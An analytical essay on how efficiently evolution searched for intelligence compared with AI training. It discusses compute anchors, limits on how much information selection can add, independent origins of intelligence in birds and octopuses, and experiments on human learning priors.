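### Blind search and partial credit

Suppose a machine has a row of 100 switches and starts only when every switch is in the right position. The correct setting is a program only 100 bits long. Someone who learns only whether the machine has started must try one setting after another. There are 2<sup>100</sup> possible settings, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, so at a billion trials a second the search would take about 20 trillion years on average.

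If a display showed how many switches were correct, the searcher could flip one switch at a time, keeping the change if the number went up and reversing it if the number went down. The machine would start after about 100 trials. The description length would be the same as before, but the search would take roughly 10<sup>28</sup> times fewer trials.

Most real searches lie in between. Suppose the display counts only complete groups of R switches, so that nine correct switches in a group of ten earn nothing. The searcher may have to try all 2<sup>R</sup> settings of each group, and for an n-bit program that gives

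search cost ≈ (n/R) × 2<sup>R</sup> trials.

With 100 switches, groups of 10 take up to about 10,000 trials, groups of 20 about five million, and groups of 50 about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Doubling the program's length only doubles the number of trials, so the group size R matters far more than the length n.

Each trial also takes time. A thief can test a lock combination in seconds, but testing a learning algorithm requires letting it learn, which in evolution required an animal to grow up.

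A page of text holds about 16,000 bits, so there are 2<sup>16,000</sup> possible pages, a number with more than 4,800 digits. Blind search could never find one particular page. If a few pages describe how the brain learns, then either a great many different pages would have worked or many partial solutions improved fitness along the way.

### Baum's compressed search

The computer scientist Eric Baum developed a theory of mind from these ideas in his book *What Is Thought?* (2004). He argues that the world has a compact underlying structure, and that a short program that handles a vast number of situations must have captured some of that structure, so it will also handle new ones. In his view, the genome is a compressed result of all the computation evolution did, and people learn quickly because they inherit it.

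Joe Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes Baum's estimates that the program in human DNA is about 80 million bits long and that evolution tried about 10<sup>35</sup> creatures. Baum's later paper, *Project to Build Programs that Understand* (2008), gives 10<sup>44</sup> creatures instead. The difference hardly matters for blind search, because even 10<sup>44</sup> trials would cover only 146 bits, or about 18 letters of text. Baum therefore considers a much better algorithm that finds the best n-bit program in n<sup>4</sup> trials. For 80 million bits, that is about 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> trials, fewer than either estimate of the number of creatures.

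He also thinks evolution got better at searching over time. As a limb develops, muscles attach to whatever bones have grown, nerves grow towards the muscles, and blood vessels grow towards cells that are short of oxygen. One mutation can therefore change a limb and leave it working. If the genome specified the bones, muscles, nerves and blood vessels separately, a longer bone would be useless without matching changes in the other three. In terms of the switches, having parts that adjust to each other made R smaller.

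Baum doubts that developers could copy the result. They could never run 10<sup>44</sup> trials, and he thinks writing the program by hand is hopeless too, partly because finding very concise programs is NP-hard. (Every known method for solving an NP-hard problem can take time that grows exponentially with the problem's size.) But NP-hardness describes the worst case. Training even a very small neural network is NP-hard, yet developers regularly get good results with enormous ones.

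He also assumed in his own project that people can shorten the search. He believed we know what our mental modules are for, though not how they work, and that programmers could use this knowledge to get "a huge jump on evolution".

### Raj's argument against a universal learner

Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, goes further and argues that no efficient universal learning algorithm exists. In his scheme, a learner must start with certain pieces of information about its environment, which he calls Microconcepts. If some are missing, it can get them only by blind change and testing. He estimates the cost of finding C missing bits as

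½ × 2<sup>R</sup> × (C/R) × L,

where L is the cost of letting one finished learner learn. This is the formula for the switches with a price on each trial. The half comes from his assumption that early, simpler learners are cheaper to test.

For a learner comparable to a person, Raj sets C to 400 million bits, L to 25 years and R to 30. The search then takes 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> years of learning, or 170 million years for a population of one billion. That is believable for evolution, but the estimate depends heavily on R, which he chose so that a single generation of a billion could cover every combination. With R at 10, the search would take about 350,000 times less learning.

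Raj hypothesizes that Microconcepts are necessary but does not prove it. He also defines evolutionary change as change whose benefit nobody could calculate in advance. His argument therefore does not cover engineers or AI systems that can predict that a change will help, so it gives little support to his conclusion that AI could not rapidly build ever more powerful AI. AGI also would not have to be universal, because it only needs to learn in our world.

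### The search measured in FLOP

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. She compared the task with several biological quantities, two of which match the inner learning and the outer search.

Her lifetime anchor is the computation one human brain does while growing up. She assumes 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or 32 years, which gives 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For the evolution anchor she adds up all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons, about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds ago. She assumes that on average 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive at once, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's that performed about 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second. That gives 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per second, or 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP in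 all.

Developers do not publish how much compute their largest training runs use, but it can be extrapolated. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If training compute grew fourfold each year, the largest run of 2026 would use about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime (Cotra) | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| GPT-4, 2022 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
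| Largest training run of 2026, extrapolated | 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| All animal brains since the first neurons (Cotra) | 10<sup>41</sup> |

The largest runs would therefore use as much computation as 5,000 human lifetimes, but still fall short of evolution's total by a factor of 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>. If computation grew fourfold each year, closing that gap would take another 22 years, and growth may well slow before then. Better algorithms would close it sooner. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later finding that Cotra underestimated the growth of effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as extra computation.

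Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only a 5 percent chance of being the right guide, partly because companies could already afford training runs of that size and none had produced a transformative system. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, replies that companies can't run an algorithm before someone discovers it. This is a fair reply, so the lack of a transformative system despite affordable hardware is only weak evidence against the compact-algorithm account.

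They also disagree about how a machine would compare with a brain. Even if the lifetime anchor is the right guide, Cotra's middle estimate is that training would take 1,000 times more computation than a brain does, partly because babies may be born with priors about faces, objects and language that researchers would need trial and error to reproduce. Byrnes expects the machine to need less computation than the brain. For example, he says one line of code for a sine wave can replace a loop of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm. This shows that a designer who understands a circuit can reproduce its function with little computation, but not how much work it takes to understand the circuit.

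In a draft, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt checked the evolution anchor by a different method. They converted the energy the Earth receives from the Sun to FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain or a human body, which gave upper limits of 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>40</sup>, somewhat below Cotra's figure. Neither estimate includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. If a simulation used as much computation for the environment as for the brains, it would have about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per second for each square metre of the Earth's surface. That might be enough for rough physics but certainly not for detailed chemistry.

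### The search measured in bits

Biologists have also asked how much information natural selection can add to a genome in each generation. The simplest method counts the offspring that fail to reproduce. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom only two reproduce. Selection has reduced 16 possibilities to two, which amounts to 3 bits of information. Mammals have fewer young, so early estimates for them were around one bit per generation or less.

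In 1999 the physicist David MacKay found that a population gains up to about one bit of information per generation if mutation is the only source of variation. When sexual reproduction recombines parents' genes, the population can gain on the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits.

The two rates imply very different amounts of change in human evolution. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) puts our common ancestor with chimpanzees only a few hundred thousand generations back. At one bit per generation, 300,000 generations add up to about 37 kilobytes, or 19 pages of text. But if G is 440 million bits, the low estimate for our functional DNA, MacKay's rate for sexual populations is about 21,000 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could in principle rewrite all of that DNA in about 21,000 generations.

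Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) prove a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They define information by how far selection shifts the outcome of evolution from what chance alone would produce. This information can grow by at most k × N × C per generation, where N is the population size and C measures, in bits, how much individuals differ in reproductive success. The factor k is 2 when selection acts on both parents and 1 when offspring have a single parent.

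Suppose, for example, that our ancestors had a breeding population of 10,000 and that the variance in their relative fitness was 0.1. C is then about 0.07, and the limit is about 1,400 bits per generation, or 54 MB over 300,000 generations, which happens to be almost the size of the whole functional genome.

Selection gets close to this limit only when it acts weakly on each gene. Strong selection can gain as little as one bit per unit of C, which in this example adds up to less than 3 kilobytes. It uses most of the fitness differences to make a favoured gene spread quickly, but only the final outcome counts as information. Hledík and colleagues say this is why some earlier limits were much tighter. In one of their simulations, very small fitness differences shifted each of 1,000 sites only slightly but maintained 88 bits in total.

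We cannot tell from a range of 3 kilobytes to 54 MB whether a small change or a large one produced the human brain. Byrnes is right that little time separates us from chimpanzees, but that does not mean selection added little information in that time.

Evolution also used a great deal of computation to find each bit. If it performed 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP to produce 440 million bits of functional DNA, each bit took more than 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP. By comparison, someone with the full display of correct switches needs one trial per bit.

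### Whether engineers can search more cheaply

Cotra's estimate of evolution's computation covers the development of the whole body, not just intelligence, and most of that computation took place in tiny animals with little pressure to become cleverer. As she points out, ecology determined how large populations were, and they were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Luck also made selection for intelligence less reliable, since a clever animal can easily starve or drown.

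Evolution also discarded most of what animals learned. Quintin Pope notes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the members of each generation perform billions of steps of learning and then die. A developer can instead save a trained network and continue training it.

Cotra cites AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the video game StarCraft II, as evidence that these savings are large. Its training took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than evolution performed in one second. If AI training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Cotra estimated a roughly 10 percent chance that transformative AI would need more computation than evolution used. It could need more if intelligence evolved through unusual luck, which is hard to rule out because observers exist only on planets where intelligence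 evolved.

Yudkowsky uses the inefficiency of evolution to argue that a rapid takeoff is plausible. He calls natural selection "slow, stupid, and blind" and supports this with two standard formulas. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has only a 2s chance of spreading through a population of size N, and spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. For a 3 percent advantage in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 percent and the time is about 875 generations. In addition, if one gene helps only in the presence of another, the other must become common first.

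An engineer can hold a whole design in mind and change several parts at once. Yudkowsky gives the example of the freely rotating wheel, which has evolved only a handful of times because the intermediate forms are so hard to evolve. He concludes that engineers should find progress easier than evolution did at every stage, although evolution started much earlier.

He then applies this to the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans, which took evolution far less time than the step from the first animals to *Homo erectus*. If engineers needed 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another 90 to reach the human level.

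The argument is weakest in assuming that AI will pass through the same stages as animals. Yudkowsky allows that engineers might match *Homo erectus* on most problems without building anything like its brain, and language models have developed in roughly that way. They learned to write essays and prove theorems without first acquiring the physical skills of a mouse, so the short distance from *Homo erectus* to us is little evidence of how far they still have to go.

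Evolution's search was inefficient, but it may still be hard to beat because it ran an enormous number of trials. Suppose that smaller populations would reduce the compute needed by a factor of a million, and clearer tests of ability by another factor of a million. The total would fall from 10<sup>41</sup> to 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, which is still 20 times the compute used in the largest training run of 2026.

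The remaining saving would have to come from foresight. Foresight could save far more than a factor of 20, because a searcher with a good theory knows which group of switches to set and how. Without such a theory, a researcher has to test designs much as evolution did, but with far fewer trials. AI research today is somewhere in between, as the K2 Team's small-scale trials of learning rates illustrate. Yudkowsky himself notes that engineers have not yet built a machine that can fully reproduce itself, a problem evolution solved before there were any animals.

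### A proof that took 167 years to find

When Byrnes compared the core of intelligence to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody knew whether a short proof existed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A version of only 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) describes computer checks that confirmed both versions.

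The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 167 years after Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859, and a proof 220 times shorter followed five days later. The first version of a result can evidently be much longer than necessary, and the shortest proof may be shorter still. A learning algorithm might likewise arrive first as a large, expensive system and soon afterwards as a simple one, but a theorem about prime numbers is no evidence that it will.

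Partial progress is also easier to check in a search for a proof than in a search for a learning algorithm. Lean can check each lemma, or intermediate result, separately, so a searcher can keep the ones already proved. A researcher with half of a learning algorithm has to train a model with it to find out whether it works, and what works in a small trial may fail in a large one.

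## Independent origins of intelligence in mammals, birds and cephalopods

Intelligence may have taken so long to evolve because natural selection is an inefficient search process, or because very few brain designs produce intelligence. The number of times it evolved independently is evidence about which explanation is right. If separate lineages became intelligent with different brains, then many designs probably work, and a learner doesn't need one very specific set of priors. Jacob Cannell's case for a gradual arrival relies partly on this inference.

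The inference concerns flexible intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so a spider's ability to hunt at birth doesn't count. The best candidates outside the mammals are parrots, corvids (the family of crows, ravens and jays) and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish).

### What the common ancestors already had

Mammals and birds descend from a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Its brain left no trace, as Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) points out, so biologists have to infer what it was like from the animal's living descendants. This ancestor had a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, most of the pallium became the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex. Birds instead have clusters of neurons, most of them in a region called the dorsal ventricular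 ridge (DVR). The ancestor also had a striatum, a deeper region involved in learning from reward, which both birds and mammals inherited, according to *Dopamine modulation of learning and memory in the prefrontal cortex*.

An experiment on turtles suggests that the cortex of their common ancestor with mammals may already have done fairly advanced visual processing. Becker, Leberstein and Shein-Idelson (2025), in *View-invariant representations in ancestral cortex*, recorded from the cortex of 11 turtles while a shape appeared repeatedly in one place on a screen and, about one time in ten, somewhere else. The cortex responded more strongly when the shape was in an unexpected place, even if the turtle had moved its head or eyes so that the image fell on a different part of the retina. Researchers had previously seen this only in the higher visual areas of mammals. But turtles have evolved separately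 from mammals for 320 million years, so they may have acquired the ability after the split.

Humans are much more distantly related to octopuses than to birds. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, date the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses to at least 560 million years ago and describe it as a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Nematodes and earthworms also descend from it. Octopuses are therefore a better test of independent origins than corvids and parrots, although those birds are better evidence of high intelligence.

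### What ravens and crows can do

In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted a set of tests that other researchers had given to chimpanzees and orangutans so that ravens could respond with their beaks. Eight hand-raised ravens attempted nine physical and six social tasks at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months of age, though one bird dropped out during the second round. In one task, the experimenter shook an empty container, and the raven had to infer from the silence that the food was in the other one.

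The ravens had their full abilities by four months. They performed very similarly to adult apes in tasks about quantities, causes, communication, social learning and other individuals' intentions. Pika and colleagues do not report the same similarity for the spatial tasks, such as tracking food while the containers change places. They also warn that some tasks measure only the beginnings of a skill. For example, a bird that follows a person's gaze may not understand what that person knows. The sample was small, and the two experimenters had raised the birds.

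A four-month-old raven has very little experience, so ravens either learn very efficiently or are born with much of what these tests measure. The same doubt applies to the best-known experiment on crows. Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik (2002), in *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows*, gave a captive crow named Betty a straight piece of wire and put a small bucket of food at the bottom of a tube. In nine of ten valid trials she bent the wire and used it to lift the bucket out. Biologists later saw wild-caught crows of her species bend twigs when making tools. Betty may have inherited a tendency to bend things, which would have made the solution much easier to find and less dependent on insight.

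### Whether birds inherited or invented their circuits

Corvid and parrot brains are small but densely packed with neurons. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), Olkowicz and colleagues dissolved brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei in a sample. They report that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, and that large parrots and corvids have at least as many forebrain neurons as some primates with much larger brains. Lewis (2016), in *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*, gives the highest counts among the 28 species as 3.14 billion for parrots and 2.17 billion for songbirds. Humans have about 86 billion.

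These counts provide little evidence about ancestry, but they help explain how such a small brain can be so capable. Both lineages seem to have become intelligent partly by adding neurons to the pallium, which supports Cannell's and Knoche's view that size matters. The counts also rule out the idea that a raven relies on a tiny network and an exceptionally good algorithm.

The evidence on wiring is harder to interpret. The mammalian neocortex repeats one basic circuit, in which some neurons receive signals from the senses, others combine them and others send the result elsewhere. *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain* (Stacho, Herold and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar repeating circuit in birds. Stacho and colleagues used polarised light to map the direction of nerve fibres in pigeon brains, and injected dyes to trace individual connections in pigeons and barn owls.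 They found that the areas for sight, hearing and touch have layers and columns much like those of the neocortex. They think it likely that birds and mammals inherited the circuit from their common ancestor and then modified it, which would mean it evolved only once.

However, the column-like circuit is absent from the areas that birds probably use for their most flexible behaviour. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* describes one of these areas, which works much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning and decisions. It has connections to all the same kinds of area as the prefrontal cortex and a rich supply of dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. The evidence from birds suggests that the repeated cortical unit in Byrnes's account isn't essential, but the same algorithm could still run on different wiring.

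In February 2025 *Science* published three studies that compared the cells of bird and mammal brains. In one of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues injected chick embryos at different ages with a chemical that labels newly formed neurons, and compared the results with mice and geckos. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), the neurons that receive sensory signals form first, whereas in mice other cortical neurons form before them. The sensory circuits also grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium in chicks and mice. The team concludes that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately.

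The geckos complicate this conclusion because they have one circuit that forms in the mammalian order and another that forms like the chick's DVR. This could also mean that the common ancestor had two circuits, and that mammals enlarged one while birds enlarged the other. But another chick circuit, outside the DVR, forms in an order that the team found in neither of the other two animals, which is easier to explain if birds evolved their circuits independently.

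*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, by Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, reports which genes are active in more than 90,000 individual cells from the chicken pallium, with the same measurements for lizards and mice. Nearly all the inhibitory neurons, which quiet other neurons, had a clear counterpart in mice, so birds and mammals probably inherited them from a common ancestor. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, were similar in the hippocampus but had mostly diverged elsewhere. Two regions of the chicken brain also start in different parts of the embryo and become more alike late in development. This weakens the argument from growth a little, because cells can evidently end up similar after starting in different places.

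The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025), compared the DNA that controls genes. It used neural networks trained to recognise a cell's type from the stretches of DNA that are open for use in it. Networks trained only on mouse or human DNA correctly identified the chicken's non-neuronal cells and its broad classes of neuron. The control codes of inhibitory neurons were very similar across species, while those of excitatory neurons varied. This is good evidence that birds and mammals still use much of the same inherited control system.

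Specialists disagree about what these results show. Quanta Magazine quotes Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, as saying that they vindicate the case for separate origins. Onur Güntürkün, one of Stacho's co-authors, thinks they fit better with the older view that birds and mammals inherited the similar circuits from a common ancestor. The most likely explanation is that birds and mammals inherited many of the same parts but evolved some of their most advanced circuits independently.

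### Octopuses and cuttlefish

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, more than many songbirds but fewer than a raven. About two thirds of them are in its arms, which can carry out much of a movement without detailed instructions from the brain. The brain is a ring of lobes around the gullet, and nothing in it corresponds to a cortex.

*The octopus genome and the evolution of cephalopod neural and morphological novelties* (Albertin, Simakov and colleagues, 2015) investigates the genetic basis of this nervous system. Some biologists had suspected that an ancestor of octopuses duplicated its whole genome, which would have provided thousands of spare genes. The study found no sign of this. Most of the genes that build the octopus nervous system also exist in much simpler invertebrates. The main exceptions were two greatly enlarged gene families, one of which produces protocadherins, proteins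 that help developing neurons tell one another apart. Octopuses have 168 protocadherin genes, more than twice as many as humans. Vertebrates enlarged the same family separately, so both lineages seem to have solved a wiring problem by expanding a gene family they had inherited.

*Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the best controlled experiments on cephalopod behaviour. Six cuttlefish could eat one food immediately or wait for live shrimp, which they prefer. If they took the immediate food, they lost the shrimp. The longest delay each animal tolerated ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. When the shrimp was in a chamber that never opened, they took the immediate food, so they were not just slow to act. The cuttlefish that waited longest also did better on a separate learning test.

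These abilities are well short of those of corvids and apes. Some ravens and chimpanzees have waited several minutes in other versions of the delay test. Octopuses can unscrew jars, escape from tanks and carry shells to use as shields, but no experiment has shown one shaping an object into a tool as Betty did. Nobody has tested cephalopods nearly as fully as the ravens, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Most octopuses live only a year or two and hatch without parents to learn from. Octopuses show that a very different nervous system can produce flexible learning, but not that it can produce anything close to human thought.

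### What evolution found only once

Convergence is evidence only about what evolved after the lineages separated. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of Rueda-Alaña's co-authors, compares the circuits of birds and mammals to the wings of birds and bats. Birds and bats evolved flight separately, but both started with an arm. Their wings are therefore evidence that an arm can become a wing without extraordinary luck, but not evidence of how hard it was to evolve an arm.

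The features that mammals, birds and cephalopods inherited from common ancestors may be the most important parts of the brain's design. Neurons and synapses that change with experience are older than the split between the octopus and human lineages. Reward learning had probably taken much of its present form by the time birds and mammals separated. Zaremba and colleagues found that chickens and mice share both main types of striatal neuron, which carry different dopamine receptors and respond to dopamine in different ways. If the brain's advantage over AI lies in how its synapses change or how it learns from reward, the decisive part may have evolved only once, and the intelligence of crows and octopuses would not be evidence that it evolved easily.

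Shulman and Bostrom use eyes to make the same point. Humans, octopuses and fruit flies have very different eyes, but all three use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same genes to control eye development, which their common ancestor had. Some obscure feature of that ancestor's nervous system could likewise have made later intelligence possible, and evolving that feature could have taken extraordinary luck.

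AI developers may not need to repeat this early work. They already have artificial neurons, effective rules for adjusting the connections and several methods of learning from reward. If these are good enough, engineers have already completed evolution's most demanding step by another route. But the child's advantage over language models means the biological versions could be much better, and convergent evolution can't show whether they are.

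The repeated evolution of intelligence also doesn't show that little search was needed. Birds and mammals each had about 300 million years and enormous populations, so intelligence could have evolved reliably in both and still have required far more search than any AI developer could run. Most lineages did not become as intelligent, including turtles, frogs and lizards, which had just as long. Evolution may have failed to find a better brain for them, or they may not have needed one enough to justify the energy it would use.

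### Why our own existence is weak evidence

The fact that human intelligence evolved on Earth tells us little about how likely it was to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that only one life-bearing planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> produces human-level intelligence. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that intelligence had evolved there, because the planets where it didn't evolve have no one to notice. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

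Repeated origins of intelligence partly avoid the observation selection effect. Observers are bound to find human-level intelligence in their own line of descent, but they could easily have found no other clever animals. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the reasoning with echolocation, bats' ability to find their way by sound. If echolocation evolves on either 1 percent of planets with observers or all of them, and the two possibilities seem equally likely at first, then finding it on Earth makes the second 100 times as likely as the first. The intelligence of crows and octopuses is similar evidence against any extremely improbable step between the first nervous systems and brains like theirs.

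Evidence that intelligence evolved independently in mammals, birds and cephalopods can't rule out luck that all these lineages shared. Shulman suggests in a set of slides that their common ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend. Early brains might be dead ends on most planets, and observers would exist only on planets where they weren't. Crows would then have benefited from the same luck as our own ancestors.

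This reasoning depends on the disputed self-sampling assumption, under which observers should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers of their kind. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to theories on which more observers exist. With this addition, the selection effect almost disappears. Someone who at first thought easy and hard evolution equally likely would conclude that easy evolution is 10<sup>1000</sup> times as likely, only because it produces that many more people. Shulman and Bostrom note that many will object to such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Under the self-indication assumption, anyone who gave an infinite population even the slightest chance would also become certain of it.

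The timing of human evolution provides some further evidence. Suppose that evolution had to complete n steps in order, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all by time t is then proportional to t<sup>n</sup>, so the few planets that succeed usually do so late. Earth may remain habitable for about another 1.1 billion years, so humans appeared after roughly 80 percent of the available time. With seven hard steps, only 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21 percent, of successful planets would succeed as early as Earth did. Under this model, a long series of hard steps is therefore unlikely, and at most one could have occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees 6 million years ago. But the model limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty, so even one could be almost impossibly hard.

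### The step that happened once

Only humans have developed science, and no crow, parrot or octopus has come close, so convergent evolution gives no direct evidence about the step from their level of intelligence to ours. A raven's brain may be good at solving the problems ravens face without being an early stage of a human-like brain. Shulman and Bostrom compare this possibility to chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that don't extend to other kinds of thinking.

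The lack of a second case is also only weak evidence that the step was hard. Humans wiped out or outlasted their closest relatives and now occupy the niche that another tool-using species would need. The first species to reach this level might therefore be alone even if the step was easy. If Cannell is right that culture made most of the difference, the change in the brain itself was also small.

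Convergence does make it less likely that partial versions of a brain-like algorithm would do almost nothing of interest, as Byrnes claims, because simpler brains were useful enough to survive in several lines of descent. Byrnes could reply that finding food is a low standard, and that nobody would pay for an AI with a crow's abilities when language models can write software. That may well be true of customers, but AI researchers would probably notice a system that learned as quickly as a four-month-old raven, and they would have some warning before anyone built one that learned like a child.

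## Whether people learn fast because of priors or because of a better learning rule

A child may learn faster than a machine because of what the child already expects, or because the child learns more from each new experience. Experimenters can't remove what evolution built into people, but they can design a task in which people's expectations no longer help and measure how quickly they still learn.

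### Taking priors away from people

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, did this with a simple game. The player steers a character across platforms and up ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, picks up a key and takes it to a door. The researchers didn't tell players any of this. They then altered the game in several ways to make different expectations useless, but kept the shortest route the same. A new group of 120 people played each version.

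| What the researchers hid or changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| The direction of gravity | About 3 minutes |
| What the arrow keys do | About 3 minutes |
| How to climb a ladder | 3.6 minutes |
| What each object is (plain blocks replace the pictures) | 4.3 minutes |
| Which surfaces a player can stand on or climb | 4.7 minutes |
| What each object is, with misleading pictures (ice cream for spikes) | 6.1 minutes |
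| Which surfaces are alike (every platform and ladder looks different) | 7.6 minutes |
| Which blocks are objects (decoys cover the platforms) | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual cues to objects and surfaces together | 20 minutes |

Without any of the visual cues, people moved almost at random and died about 40 times, compared with three times in the original version. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, and the 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty.

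Even these players could still use a lot of prior knowledge. Things still fell down, the left key still moved the character left, and they knew that a game has a goal. When the researchers also reversed gravity and shuffled the keys, they could barely finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

This game was too hard for the learning algorithms of the time, so the team compared people with a machine on a smaller one. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish it, and 6,500 when unfamiliar textures replaced the pictures. A reinforcement learning agent with built-in curiosity needed about 4 million in both cases. So even without familiar pictures, people were about 600 times more efficient than the agent. We can't tell from this experiment whether that remaining advantage comes from the priors people kept or from a better learning rule.

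The priors that mattered most also appear earliest in life. Infants seem to expect distinct, solid objects by two months and to group things by similarity at three to five months, but they cannot reliably tell a step from a cliff until about 18 months. This is consistent with an inherited prior about objects, but infants also take in a fair amount of visual data in their first two months.

### Giving priors to a machine

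The opposite experiment is to build human-like priors into a machine. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built such priors into a program called EMPA and compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. People saw only coloured blocks, so they could not recognise a key or an enemy by its picture.

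EMPA does not have to learn to see, because it receives a list of the objects and their positions. It then repeats three steps:

1. It works out which sets of rules would explain what has happened so far. A set of rules states how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and how the game is won or lost.
2. It picks something to aim for, either winning or bringing together two kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch.
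3. It imagines many sequences of moves under the most probable rules and plays the best one.

EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and EMPA did better than people on about two thirds of them. A standard deep learning agent, DDQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

EMPA had a large advantage because the games were written in a special description language, and EMPA's hypotheses included only rules that this language could express. Ten kinds of object allow more than 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> possible games, but picking one out takes only about 125 bits of evidence. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach might not work as well where the world matches the agent's assumptions less closely.

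When the team replaced EMPA's purposeful exploration with random moves, or removed parts of its planner, EMPA failed about as many games as DDQN did, even though it still had the right language. Learning at human speed seems to require both priors about how games work and a good way of exploring and planning.

It is also hard to say which parts of EMPA are priors. Its tendency to test unfamiliar pairs of objects could count as a prior about where useful information lies or as part of the learning algorithm. The same is true of the expectation that similar things behave alike. The more general a prior is, the less its label matters compared with whether researchers could find it easily.

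### Skills too recent for evolution

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks general learning ability matters more than priors. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he granted that evolution may explain why people are good at seeing and moving, since our ancestors did both for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and those are too recent to have shaped the brain. He thinks this suggests people may have "better machine learning, period".

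A defender of priors can reply that people reuse old priors in new domains. Programming, for example, may draw on the same sense of cause and effect that our ancestors needed to make tools.

Video games test this reply because they are also too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. People learn them in minutes, which by Sutskever's reasoning would be evidence of a better learning rule. But the players in Dubey and colleagues' experiment were eleven times slower without their usual cues about objects and surfaces. Quick learning in a new domain can therefore depend on old priors, so the newness of mathematics doesn't show that people learn it without them. EMPA also shows that a few assumptions about objects, contact and goals can help in dozens of unfamiliar games.

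But games are an easy case for the reply. Designers put ladders and keys in them because players already know what those are for, and algebra contains nothing so familiar. Sutskever's argument is therefore still somewhat persuasive for abstract subjects. A better test would be to teach people some new mathematics with and without familiar images, such as number lines or piles of objects, and compare how much practice they needed.

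Sutskever also mentioned that neurons may do more computation than we think. If so, people might have a better learning rule, but one that takes a lot of computation to run.

### Learning with years of experience behind you

Samuel Knoche argues that many comparisons between people and AI are unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent most of two decades learning how things move, whereas a new neural network starts with almost nothing.

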